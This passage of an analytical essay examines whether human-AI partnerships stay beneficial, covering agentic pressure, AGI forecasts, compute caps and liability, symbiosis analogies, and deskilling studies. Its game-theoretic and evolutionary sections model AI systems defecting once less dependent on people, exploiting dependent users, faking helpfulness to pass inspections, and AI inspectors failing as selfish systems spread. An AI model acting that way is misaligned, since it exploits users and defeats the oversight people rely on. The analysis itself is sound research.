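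The second reason is that agents can be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next. Researchers who review a medical trial's results as they come in, for example, can often stop the trial after a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would need. Gwern adds that an agent can do anything a tool can by taking no action beyond answering. The best agent should therefore at least match the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

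This argument comes close to proving its claim about ability, but it doesn't account for the harm accidents could cause. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the change, but says "the pressure will always be there". Language models could count as a counterexample, because they get much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no action. But developers have since turned those same models into agents, so they don't show that a capable tool would remain a tool.

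Good advice could also lead people to give an AI autonomy. *Tools want to become agents* describes a user who asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may well be to let the AI pursue the goal. The AI could recommend this without wanting power. The user can refuse, but would then have to choose a plan that looks worse.

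Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that companies are making AI systems more agentic because their users want it. This has proved correct. The argument is weakest for work where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot, because buyers then also have a reason to want a person involved.

### A temporary lead

AI overtakes people in some fields sooner than in others. In *Cyborg Periods*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) divide the history of a field into three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, and teams of both outperform either alone. In the AI period, people add nothing or make the results worse. Some fields might skip the middle stage, and others might never reach the last one.

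A comment under the post suggests telling the periods apart by the best way to spend $1,000 on a project. In a human period, it is best to spend it all on people, and in an AI period, all on AI. In a cyborg period, the best mix includes both, and neither share would drop to zero even if its price changed tenfold. The test is useful because it accounts for speed and cost as well as quality.

In 2023, Kulveit and Hadshar wrote that chess was already in the AI period. Some commenters objected that a team can't be worse than the engine, because the person can always play the engine's move. That is true of an ideal team, but a person who only plays the engine's moves contributes nothing. Another commenter guessed that a million dollars of extra computing would improve the play more than the person could. Gwern puts the turning point in advanced chess at around 2007, when human errors as trivial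 as a misclick increasingly decided games. By that estimate, chess had a cyborg period of about a decade after Deep Blue.

In 2023 they placed programming in its cyborg period, and it still seems to be there, because companies still pay for human review. But the work has shifted from writing code to checking it.

Mathematics has moved faster. Alpöge helped Claude with the Riemann hypothesis, but Claude devised the core of the 3-SAT algorithm without help, so the cyborg period in research mathematics may have begun and started to end within a few years. Some of the tidying up no longer needs much human work either. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

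AI research matters most, because progress there speeds up progress everywhere else. The evaluation group METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. People still do part of this work, so AI research seems to be in its cyborg period. Outsiders may soon be able to see how long that period lasts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents and where the computing power goes.

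Running a company, which Kulveit and Hadshar place in the human period, shows less sign of change. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers one explanation for AI's slower progress in ordinary jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he recalls arguing for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Someone who has worked at a firm for ten years has learned things that nobody wrote down.

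Kulveit and Hadshar thought that even brief cyborg periods could be decisive. During these periods, people working with AI are more powerful than before, can see more clearly what very advanced AI will be like, and still make the decisions about deploying it. The order in which fields change also matters. If AI improves alignment research or negotiation between rivals before it takes over AI research, people are better equipped to handle what follows.

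So far the order of events looks unfavourable. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Christiano describes a hope that AI systems will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself. They would then do the decisive alignment work when people were least able to follow it.

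### How much time is there?

Forecasts of when AI will no longer need people differ by more than twenty years, partly because they concern different milestones.

The earliest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. That milestone compares AI alone with people alone, so a cyborg period could continue beyond it. Their next milestone is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks.

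Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil, who expects a longer wait, put it at about 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep making research much more efficient with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence that it can is too weak.

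| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI preferable to the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

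The institute's experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming this happened, they gave a 25 per cent chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median date of 2047.

The late dates deserve somewhat less weight because the survey closed in May, before the autumn's mathematical breakthroughs, and some of its short-term forecasts were soon out of date. The median expert guessed that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. METR measured a model at just over three hours while the survey was still open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the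 previous 18 months of progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

The earliest dates have their own weakness, which is that the forecasts behind them can change quickly. Lifland and colleagues changed their minds largely because of METR's estimate, from which they calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that much acceleration by November, and they have no firm explanation for the underestimate.

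If autonomous general intelligence arrived in 2027, only the software route would be available in time. People already use its tools, and the difficulty is keeping them useful once AI can do the whole job. Arrival in 2040 would give developers of brain implants about 14 years to show that an implant can make a healthy person think better. It would still be too early for genetically enhanced researchers, who could start work in the early 2050s at best. The panel's figures give those researchers a better chance. Multiplying 80 per cent by one half gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of such an AI by 2050, which leaves about a 60 per cent chance that it would not have arrived by then.

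### Limits on autonomy and computing power

Governments could restrict the autonomous systems that human-AI partnerships would compete with. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He proposes preventing that combination and building "Tool AI", which would lack at least one of the three or carry strong guarantees of control. Examples include a very capable general system that answers questions but can't act by itself, and a self-driving car, which acts by itself but only drives. People would stay closely involved and make the important decisions. If every company followed this rule, a partnership would not have to compete with a fully autonomous rival.

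Aguirre would back this up with two caps on computing. The first would limit the total computation behind a model's output to 10²⁷ operations, and the second its running speed to 10²⁰ operations a second. Very few companies make the necessary chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the caps through those companies.

A speed limit would help partnerships directly, because it would reduce s in Amdahl's law. If the AI in the earlier example were only ten times as fast as a person, the pair would finish the report in 19 hours and the AI alone in ten. The pair would then be about half as fast as the AI alone, instead of one-eleventh as fast. But Aguirre's initial cap is far too high to have this effect, since it corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at once. He intends the caps mainly to prevent superintelligence.

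Better algorithms could also make the caps obsolete. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to recognise images equally well fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in five years (2.5⁵ is about 98). Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, already used no more than 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of the cap. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. A commenter replied that the largest models may have used more.

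Aguirre concedes in a footnote that trying hard to increase one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to make a very capable general system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training systems with little ability to plan ahead, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Gwern's argument implies that such systems would be less useful, so every user would have a reason to remove the restriction. The proposal therefore needs continuing enforcement in every country able to build the systems, starting with the United States and China.

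### Making somebody pay for mistakes

Liability law could make autonomy more expensive without banning it. Under Aguirre's proposal, anyone who develops or hosts a system with all three dangerous properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they were not at fault. All the companies involved would share the liability, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Companies could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or safely controllable.

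Strict liability, under which a company pays for damage whether or not it was at fault, favours human-AI partnerships wherever the human prevents more damage than they cost to employ. Suppose a human reviewer costs $1,000 per job, and removing the reviewer adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $2,000, so a company that always has to pay will keep the reviewer. If victims must prove fault and can do so in only one case in ten, the company expects to pay $200 and saves money by removing the reviewer.

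Liability works less well for the largest harms. A company can't pay for a disaster worth more than everything it owns, and nobody can sue after human extinction. So Aguirre also wants judges to be able to halt dangerous projects, and regulators to license powerful systems before companies build them.

Legislators could go further and require a responsible person to approve each important action. But it is easier to make someone sign off on an action than to make them review it carefully. Gwern describes American drone operations in which a shortage of pilots and heavy workloads seemed to be turning human oversight into a formality. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would audit only afterwards. An approval rule protects the partnership only if the person has the time, information and authority to refuse. Providing these slows the work, so employers will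 be tempted to cut back on them.

### Slowing down

A deliberate slowdown would give people longer to use the lead they still have. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and no company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve science problems.

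Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One that is especially important for partnerships is that loss doesn't measure the effects of the second stage of training, so a company could stay within the limit and still train the same model into a much better agent. A slowdown that preserved the human role would have to restrict that training too.

Forecasters don't expect deliberate pacing to delay AI for long. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (2026), Oscar reports that a Swift Centre panel gave a 19 per cent chance of at least a year's delay to AI that outperforms top experts. Oscar estimates that adding the panel's answers to the AI Futures Project's dates makes the median date seven to nine months later. The forecasters thought that America's limited lead over China would constrain any pause, and that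 a longer one would need government action, perhaps after an AI-caused catastrophe. Christiano wants the companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence.

The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its length. Suppose companies froze AI at its present speed, and better interfaces then cut the person's share of the report from ten hours to five. The pair would finish about 17 times as fast as an unaided person, up from nine, but an AI that could do the whole report would still be 100 times as fast. A pause therefore does little for people in fields where AI can already do the whole job reliably, but it helps where AI still fails without them, because it keeps their contribution necessary for longer. A pause of seven to nine months would be long enough to improve the software people use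 to work with models, but far too short for an enhanced child to grow up.

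## What makes a symbiosis stable, and would one between humans and AI be stable?

A pause would give people more time to work in partnership with AI, but that would help them only if the partnership stayed good for them. Natural partnerships often stay good for both sides, although either side could usually gain by cheating. Legumes such as peas house bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, which are small swellings on their roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which the plant needs, and the plant supplies carbon compounds made by photosynthesis. Fixing nitrogen uses a lot of the bacteria's resources. According to *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, a strain that fixed less might produce more offspring inside the nodule, giving it an advantage over strains that fix more.

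*Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* reports that cheats and cooperative partners can persist side by side over long evolutionary time. If cheating always gave an advantage, cheats would take over and the plants would be feeding parasites. A stable mutualism can therefore tolerate some cheating, as long as something keeps it from spreading.

### What keeps cheating from spreading

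One safeguard against conflict in a symbiosis is for hosts to pass their partners on to their offspring. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria that joined with another microbe. Because cells pass on their mitochondria, a mitochondrion that killed its cell would die with it, and one that helped the cell multiply would multiply too. But such strict inheritance is very rare elsewhere in nature. The few examples in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* include a parasite, the bacterium *Wolbachia* in wasps, so inheritance does not always prevent conflict.

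Other species choose between partners. Cleaner fish feed by picking parasites off other fish, their clients, but some also bite healthy flesh. Client fish recognise these cheats and avoid them, as *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* describes. This works only if the client can tell which cleaners cheat and has another cleaner to visit.

Legumes can also cut off bacteria that they have already taken in. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) simulated cheating in a small relative of alfalfa by giving some plants mutant bacteria that could not fix nitrogen. They kept other plants in air in which argon replaced the nitrogen, so that even normal bacteria had none to fix. The plants responded by shutting down functions that support the bacteria and switching on defences, which biologists call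 a sanction. Peas sanction whole nodules rather than single cells, so a cheat may escape if it shares a nodule with productive bacteria.

A symbiosis is sometimes stable simply because each side needs the other. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* simulates a plant and a fungus that trade resources. Under some conditions, any change that harms one also harms the other, because a partner that grows less has less to share. The partnership then stays stable without any mechanism against cheating.

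That protection ends when one side stops needing the other. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives the example of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria after it acquired a chemical pathway that made them unnecessary. The number of horses and mules in the United States also fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though the animals had not become worse at their work.

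### Which of these checks apply to AI

An AI model's survival does not depend on the survival of any particular user. If a chatbot's advice ruins someone, the same model keeps serving millions of others. The company that runs the model depends on its customers as a group, which gives it some reason to look after them. But it can also replace the model overnight, leaving each user with a new partner they did not choose.

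The strongest check at present is people's ability to choose between assistants and leave one they dislike. A similar check works for client fish because they can feel when a cleaner fish bites them. But the user of an assistant that is nearly always right may not notice when it is wrong, and many people enjoy flattery. Leaving also becomes harder once an assistant holds years of someone's notes. If the few leading companies train their models in similar ways, a user who switches may find the same flaw in the new assistant.

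Companies can also sanction a model that behaves badly by retraining or withdrawing it. But when a legume's bacteria cheat, the legume both bears the loss and cuts them off. With AI, the user bears the loss and the company decides how to respond. A company may withdraw a model that is good for its users but loses money, and keep one that users can't stop using. Regulators and courts can correct some of this, but they usually act later than the company and know less.

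Humans and AI systems depend on each other unequally. AI systems need people as a group for chips, electricity, repairs and revenue, but they hardly need any one user, while a user may come to need a particular assistant a great deal. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) describes how the relationship could become parasitic. Asking a chatbot takes less effort than investigating something oneself. As people get out of practice, investigating takes even more effort, so they ask more often and become less able to check the answers, while the chatbot keeps gaining information about the world through them.

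Hu-Bolz and Stovold modelled this loop as a stochastic game, in which each move changes the odds of what happens next, and used measures of shared information to test whether user and machine behave as a single individual. Their simulated user, machine and environment have only two states each, and they chose how strongly each influences the others. The model is therefore a way to look for such a merger, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT is a parasite. Experiments are needed to find out whether real users lose their skills.

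### Inheriting a parent's AI

Inheritance is the check that human-AI partnerships most clearly lack, and the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has described how a society could supply it. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) starts from the few occasions when separate living things became parts of a new individual that reproduces as a whole, as when single cells became multicellular organisms. Natural selection can act on such wholes only if they differ from one another, reproduce, and have offspring that resemble them.

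Each pair of a person and their AI already differs from other pairs, but the pairs don't reproduce. Rainey points out that they would under a simple rule, in which every child receives a device with a copy of whatever a parent's device learned from that parent. This wouldn't require changing human genes. Pairs that did well would leave more pairs like themselves, so an AI that harmed its user's chances of raising children would leave fewer copies.

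An experiment with bacteria illustrates how an outside rule can turn two partners into a unit of selection. Researchers put equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they picked 30 of these communities and used two samples from each to start new ones. When they picked at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they picked the communities closest to yellow, meaning an even mix, both colours survived because selection between communities overcame the green bacteria's growth advantage.

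Rainey expects selection on human-AI pairs to make the partners more dependent on each other, until the rule is no longer needed. He thinks copying from one parent would probably work best, by analogy with mitochondria, which would likely come into harmful conflict if they were inherited from both parents. He also worries that a government or a religious group could tamper with what gets copied.

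The main difficulty is that Rainey's mechanism is too slow to make a partnership safe before autonomous AGI arrives. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) estimates that a human generation of 25 to 30 years spans 25 to 120 cycles of training and deploying AI. Thirty-five rounds of selection on human families would take roughly a thousand years, during which developers would have replaced the AI between about 900 and 4,200 times. These updates would also weaken the inheritance. If every child's device ran the company's latest model, only the family's notes and settings would pass from parent to child.

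### Which partnerships could reproduce

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg took the idea further in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs of a transition in AI's influence on careers and the choice of romantic partners, and people's reliance on it for memory and decisions. They imagine a future in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the centre for information, though they call the idea speculative.

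*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) examines transitions in which the new component comes from within the lineage, as AI comes from human activity. Rainey considers three forms that AI could take. It could remain a lasting infrastructure that companies update but that has no offspring, as is broadly true of today's language models. This could change which people do well and have children, but human-AI pairs would not reproduce as units. AI systems could instead copy themselves and evolve as lineages of their own, then form partnerships with people. Or children could inherit AI from their parents, as Rainey proposed earlier. Only self-copying AI and inherited AI could produce a human-AI composite that reproduces. With self-copying AI, the partners could have conflicting interests and would need sanctions or a choice of partners to keep them cooperating.

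Rainey also applies the idea to businesses. A company could store its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI system, copy the system to a new site and recruit people there. The new business would resemble its parent, and competition would favour the kinds that spread best. This seems more plausible in the near term than family inheritance, because a company can open a branch in months. But Rainey expects the businesses that spread to hire and keep people who comply with the AI's routines.

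Such a composite could be very stable and still be bad for the people in it. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg, however, says such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms. That may be a fair summary of evolution, but people, unlike mitochondria, care about who is in control, and for them this would be the kind of disempowerment that McCoy calls a zoo.

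Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that partners can become a new unit of selection without becoming a new mind, and that their thinking can become more integrated without creating a new unit of selection. For Shi, a human-AI pair would form a cognitive individual only if both partners maintained shared representations of events, used them across many kinds of thinking and revised them together in line with the person's goals. This is the highest of five levels of integration, the lowest of which is ordinary tool use. A navigation system remains an external aid even if someone cannot get around without it. Nobody has established that any human-AI pair has reached the highest level.

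Under Musk's plan to merge with AI, an implant might let a person and an AI think together very closely without giving them a shared fate. The model behind the implant could still outlive its user and serve others, so it would lack the shared fate that stops mitochondria from working against their host cells.

### When one partner can do without the other

Without shared descendants, a partnership between parties with their own interests lasts only while each does better by staying. A repeated game can illustrate this. A partner gets b in each round it cooperates and a larger amount, d, in the round it defects. The other then ends the partnership, and in every later round the defector gets only its outside option, o, which is what it can get without the partnership. Each side weights the next round by δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is lower if that side is impatient or thinks the partnership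 may end anyway.

Cooperating forever is worth b/(1 − δ), and defecting now is worth d + δo/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth at least as much when

δ ≥ (d − b)/(d − o)

With b = 3 and d = 5, the threshold depends on the outside option as follows:

| Outside option | Lowest δ at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 |
| 3 | None below 1 |

Suppose both sides start with an outside option of 1, so both need a δ of at least 0.5. The AI's outside option rises as it becomes able to do more without people. When that option reaches 2.8, the AI needs a δ of about 0.91, so it has to care about the next round almost as much as this one. Even a perfectly patient AI would then defect if its company had a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing it each round, because its δ could be no higher than 0.9. Once the outside option reaches 3, the AI gets as much alone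 as it does from cooperating, so it has no reason to pass up the gain from defecting.

Growing dependence, by contrast, lowers the human threshold. If a person gets out of practice and could earn only 0 alone, their threshold falls to 0.4. This makes them more likely to stay, but it doesn't restrain the AI.

Dependence on the AI also makes people easier to exploit. By the same formula, the smallest payment for which someone will keep cooperating is (1 − δ)d + δo. With δ at 0.9 and d at 5, a person whose outside option is 1 needs at least 1.4 a round. If their outside option falls to 0, they will stay for 0.5, which is half of what they could earn alone before they came to depend on the AI. One-sided dependence can therefore make parasitism stable, because the person would do even worse by leaving.

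A stronger outside option for the AI may not end the partnership at once. An AI with an outside option of 3 and a δ of 0.9 would keep cooperating if it got 3.2 a round instead of 3, so people could keep the partnership going by giving up a little more. They might see their terms get steadily worse long before the partnership ended.

If an AI has no interests of its own, the game doesn't apply to it, because nothing would count as a payoff. The other player is then the company or person who controls the AI, and stability depends on how much that party still needs the user. The game also leaves out an AI that cares about the user for their own sake, which might stay even when it could do better elsewhere.

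It also fits poorly when people can't detect a defection or tell who committed it. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* describes the same problem in biology, where strategies based on returning favours require partners to remember past dealings and recognise individuals. An AI model may run as millions of copies under several brand names, so someone who abandons an assistant could meet the same model again in their bank's software. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) objects more generally that classical game theory assumes every player has human-like beliefs and desires, which researchers can't simply assume of an AI. This objection has less force if the consequences of an AI's behaviour reliably change how it behaves, whatever is going on inside it.

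### What happens if the AI can change the terms

The game treats each side's outside option as fixed, but a powerful AI could make people's outside option worse, for instance by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni builds a bargaining model around this possibility. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, which for people could be less than they had before AI existed. They might then accept a peaceful agreement that leaves them worse off than if AI had never arrived.

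In the model, an AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most the share of its output that depends on their cooperation. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before, so they can get enough through exchange only while more than a fifth of the AI's output depends on them. This condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, so a very powerful AI could still be a good partner if enough of its output depended on people. People can also gain leverage by being able to impose losses on the AI, but these losses have to keep growing with what it can produce.

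Once the AI needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them, they stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. Mohseni measures this care by the weight α that the AI puts on human welfare, from 0 to 1, and shows that it must be at least

κx/(κx + h)

where κ is the AI's capability, x is the share of resources people need and h is their welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model's units. With x at 0.2, the minimum is 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. The exact numbers depend on the choice of units, so only the upward trend means much.

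Even the rise in the minimum depends on the AI having goals that no amount of resources would satisfy. The rise would also stop if technology reduced the share people need as fast as AI became more capable, because κx would then stay constant. The researcher Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI that doesn't need people has less reason to harm them, and Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything from them. The argument that partnership can't replace alignment is therefore stronger than the argument that alignment has to be nearly perfect. Both arguments depend on AI eventually no longer needing people, which the model isn't meant to prove.

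### Helping the AI that helps people

Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems bargain or have aims. They model competing families of AI systems, each of which divides its resources between helping people and making more copies of itself. Occasionally a failure, such as a flaw in their common software, hits every copy in a family, and people help restore them.

Needing people makes these systems helpful only if people favour the ones that helped them. Helping then makes a system more likely to be restored after its next failure. If people restore every AI equally, the families that put no resources into helping grow fastest. Suppose failures hit 2 per cent of training cycles and helping uses up 10 per cent of a system's resources. If people always restore the helpful systems and never the others, selection favours a family that helps 20 per cent of the time.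 It favours no helping if people's judgements of which systems helped are right less than about 86 per cent of the time, or if the AI's own ability to recover reaches about a fifth of what people provide.

People may also stop checking which systems are helpful. Checking takes effort, and everyone benefits when AI behaves better, so each person would rather leave it to others. Even if AI is somewhat helpful, that may not be enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with an AI that could partly restore itself. Humans came out ahead within ten generations in only 52 per cent of the runs, which differed only in when the failures happened.

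Nobody knows the real values, so the thresholds are not forecasts. The model also leaves out the companies that now decide which systems to copy. But it explains why sanctions matter even when an AI still depends on people, just as legumes need a way to cut off bad bacteria even though those bacteria can't live in the nodule without the plant.

Harsher penalties are not always better. Suppose real helpfulness reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, faking it reduces growth by 15 per cent, and inspectors misjudge one system in ten. If the penalty for failing inspection is too light, selfish systems still do best. If it is too heavy, helpful systems lose so much growth from mistaken failures that fakers overtake them. With these figures, Lo and Zhao find that helpful systems do best only when the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's new copies.

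Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, also finds that both too little and too much governance can lead to bad outcomes, including domination and a lock-in that brings little benefit. The finding that governance helps is partly assumed, because the model includes governance as a stabilising force.

Stability also depends on who inspects the AI systems. In Mohseni's model, AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, so a selfish system that leaves people nothing has an advantage over one that leaves them a fifth. Sanctions cancel this advantage only if they take at least a fifth of the selfish systems' resources on average. Catching half of these systems and taking half the resources of those caught would be enough, since the average loss would be a quarter. But if the inspectors come from the same AI population, detection gets worse as selfish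 systems spread, and the selfish systems take over once they make up more than 20 per cent of the population.

People could try to settle the terms in advance, while AI still needs them. Both sides might gain from a deal, but a party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep its terms later. People may therefore do better to halt AI development while they can. Mohseni recommends building ways to bind AI to future terms before people lose that option. These would have to work even on a system that might someday outthink whoever enforces them.

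## Does the partnership leave people more capable or more dependent?

People can hold an AI, or the company behind it, to good terms only if they notice when the terms get worse and can still manage without it. Both abilities depend partly on how working with AI affects people.

Most studies measure how well people perform with the AI. Fewer test how well the same people perform after losing it, and studies rarely measure control, meaning how much say the person has in what the pair does. These measures can move in different directions. A driver with a navigation system finds more addresses and may forget the way around town, but still chooses the destination. A recruiter whose software discards nine applications in ten before anyone reads them can still judge an application well, but has little say in who gets the job.

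### Practising with answers and practising with hints

The clearest case of AI raising performance while lowering unaided skill is a randomised trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 and published in *PNAS* in 2025. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute sessions of mathematics practice in which one group had only textbooks and notes, and another also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

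Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that GPT Base raised students' practice scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used GPT Tutor did no worse. GPT Tutor's hints therefore prevented the harm, but the gain it produced in practice didn't carry over into the exam.

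Adults can show a similar effect within 15 minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments. In the first, 354 people worked on fraction problems, and about half could consult GPT-5, which already had the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning for the last three problems. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

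That gap is probably too large. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they tested all 667 participants without AI beforehand. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, or a fifth of a standard deviation, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment tested reading comprehension, and the three together had 1,222 participants.

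In the second experiment, the 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group's 77 per cent. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI. Those who ignored it solved 89 per cent, even though they had no more help than the control group, so the difference probably reflects who chose to ignore it. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints. The Turkish trial is better evidence for hints because the researchers decided which students got them.

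The best-known study in this area provides weaker evidence. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and most of them could not quote accurately from an essay they had just written. A brain that does less during an easier task isn't necessarily harmed, though some people took the results as evidence of damage. Only 18 people returned to swap methods in the session that could have shown a lasting effect. Critics also questioned the analysis of the recordings, and Liu and colleagues list the study among earlier work that relied on small samples.

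### Learning to program with an assistant

People who supervise AI at work need to learn enough to recognise its mistakes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects this learning. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

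The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, reports average scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions. The biggest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. The control group ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, so they practised the skill that a supervisor of AI most needs.

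The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
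| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and their members again chose their own methods. Still, the people who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher. If larger trials confirm this, people could keep learning while taking only slightly longer to finish their work.

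Shen and Tamkin expect more harm from agents, because users who don't have to write detailed questions think less about the problem. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) supports this, finding that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. Better design may help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people handed less of their thinking to AI when they received metacognitive feedback, or feedback on how they were thinking.

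Losing access to AI doesn't always leave people worse off. Tsipursky mentions a field study in which inexperienced employees seemed to keep what they had learned with AI's help. In another study, which Shen and Tamkin cite, consultants gained technical abilities from AI but lost them when they no longer had access to it. That study's researchers compared AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

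### Can experts lose a skill they already have?

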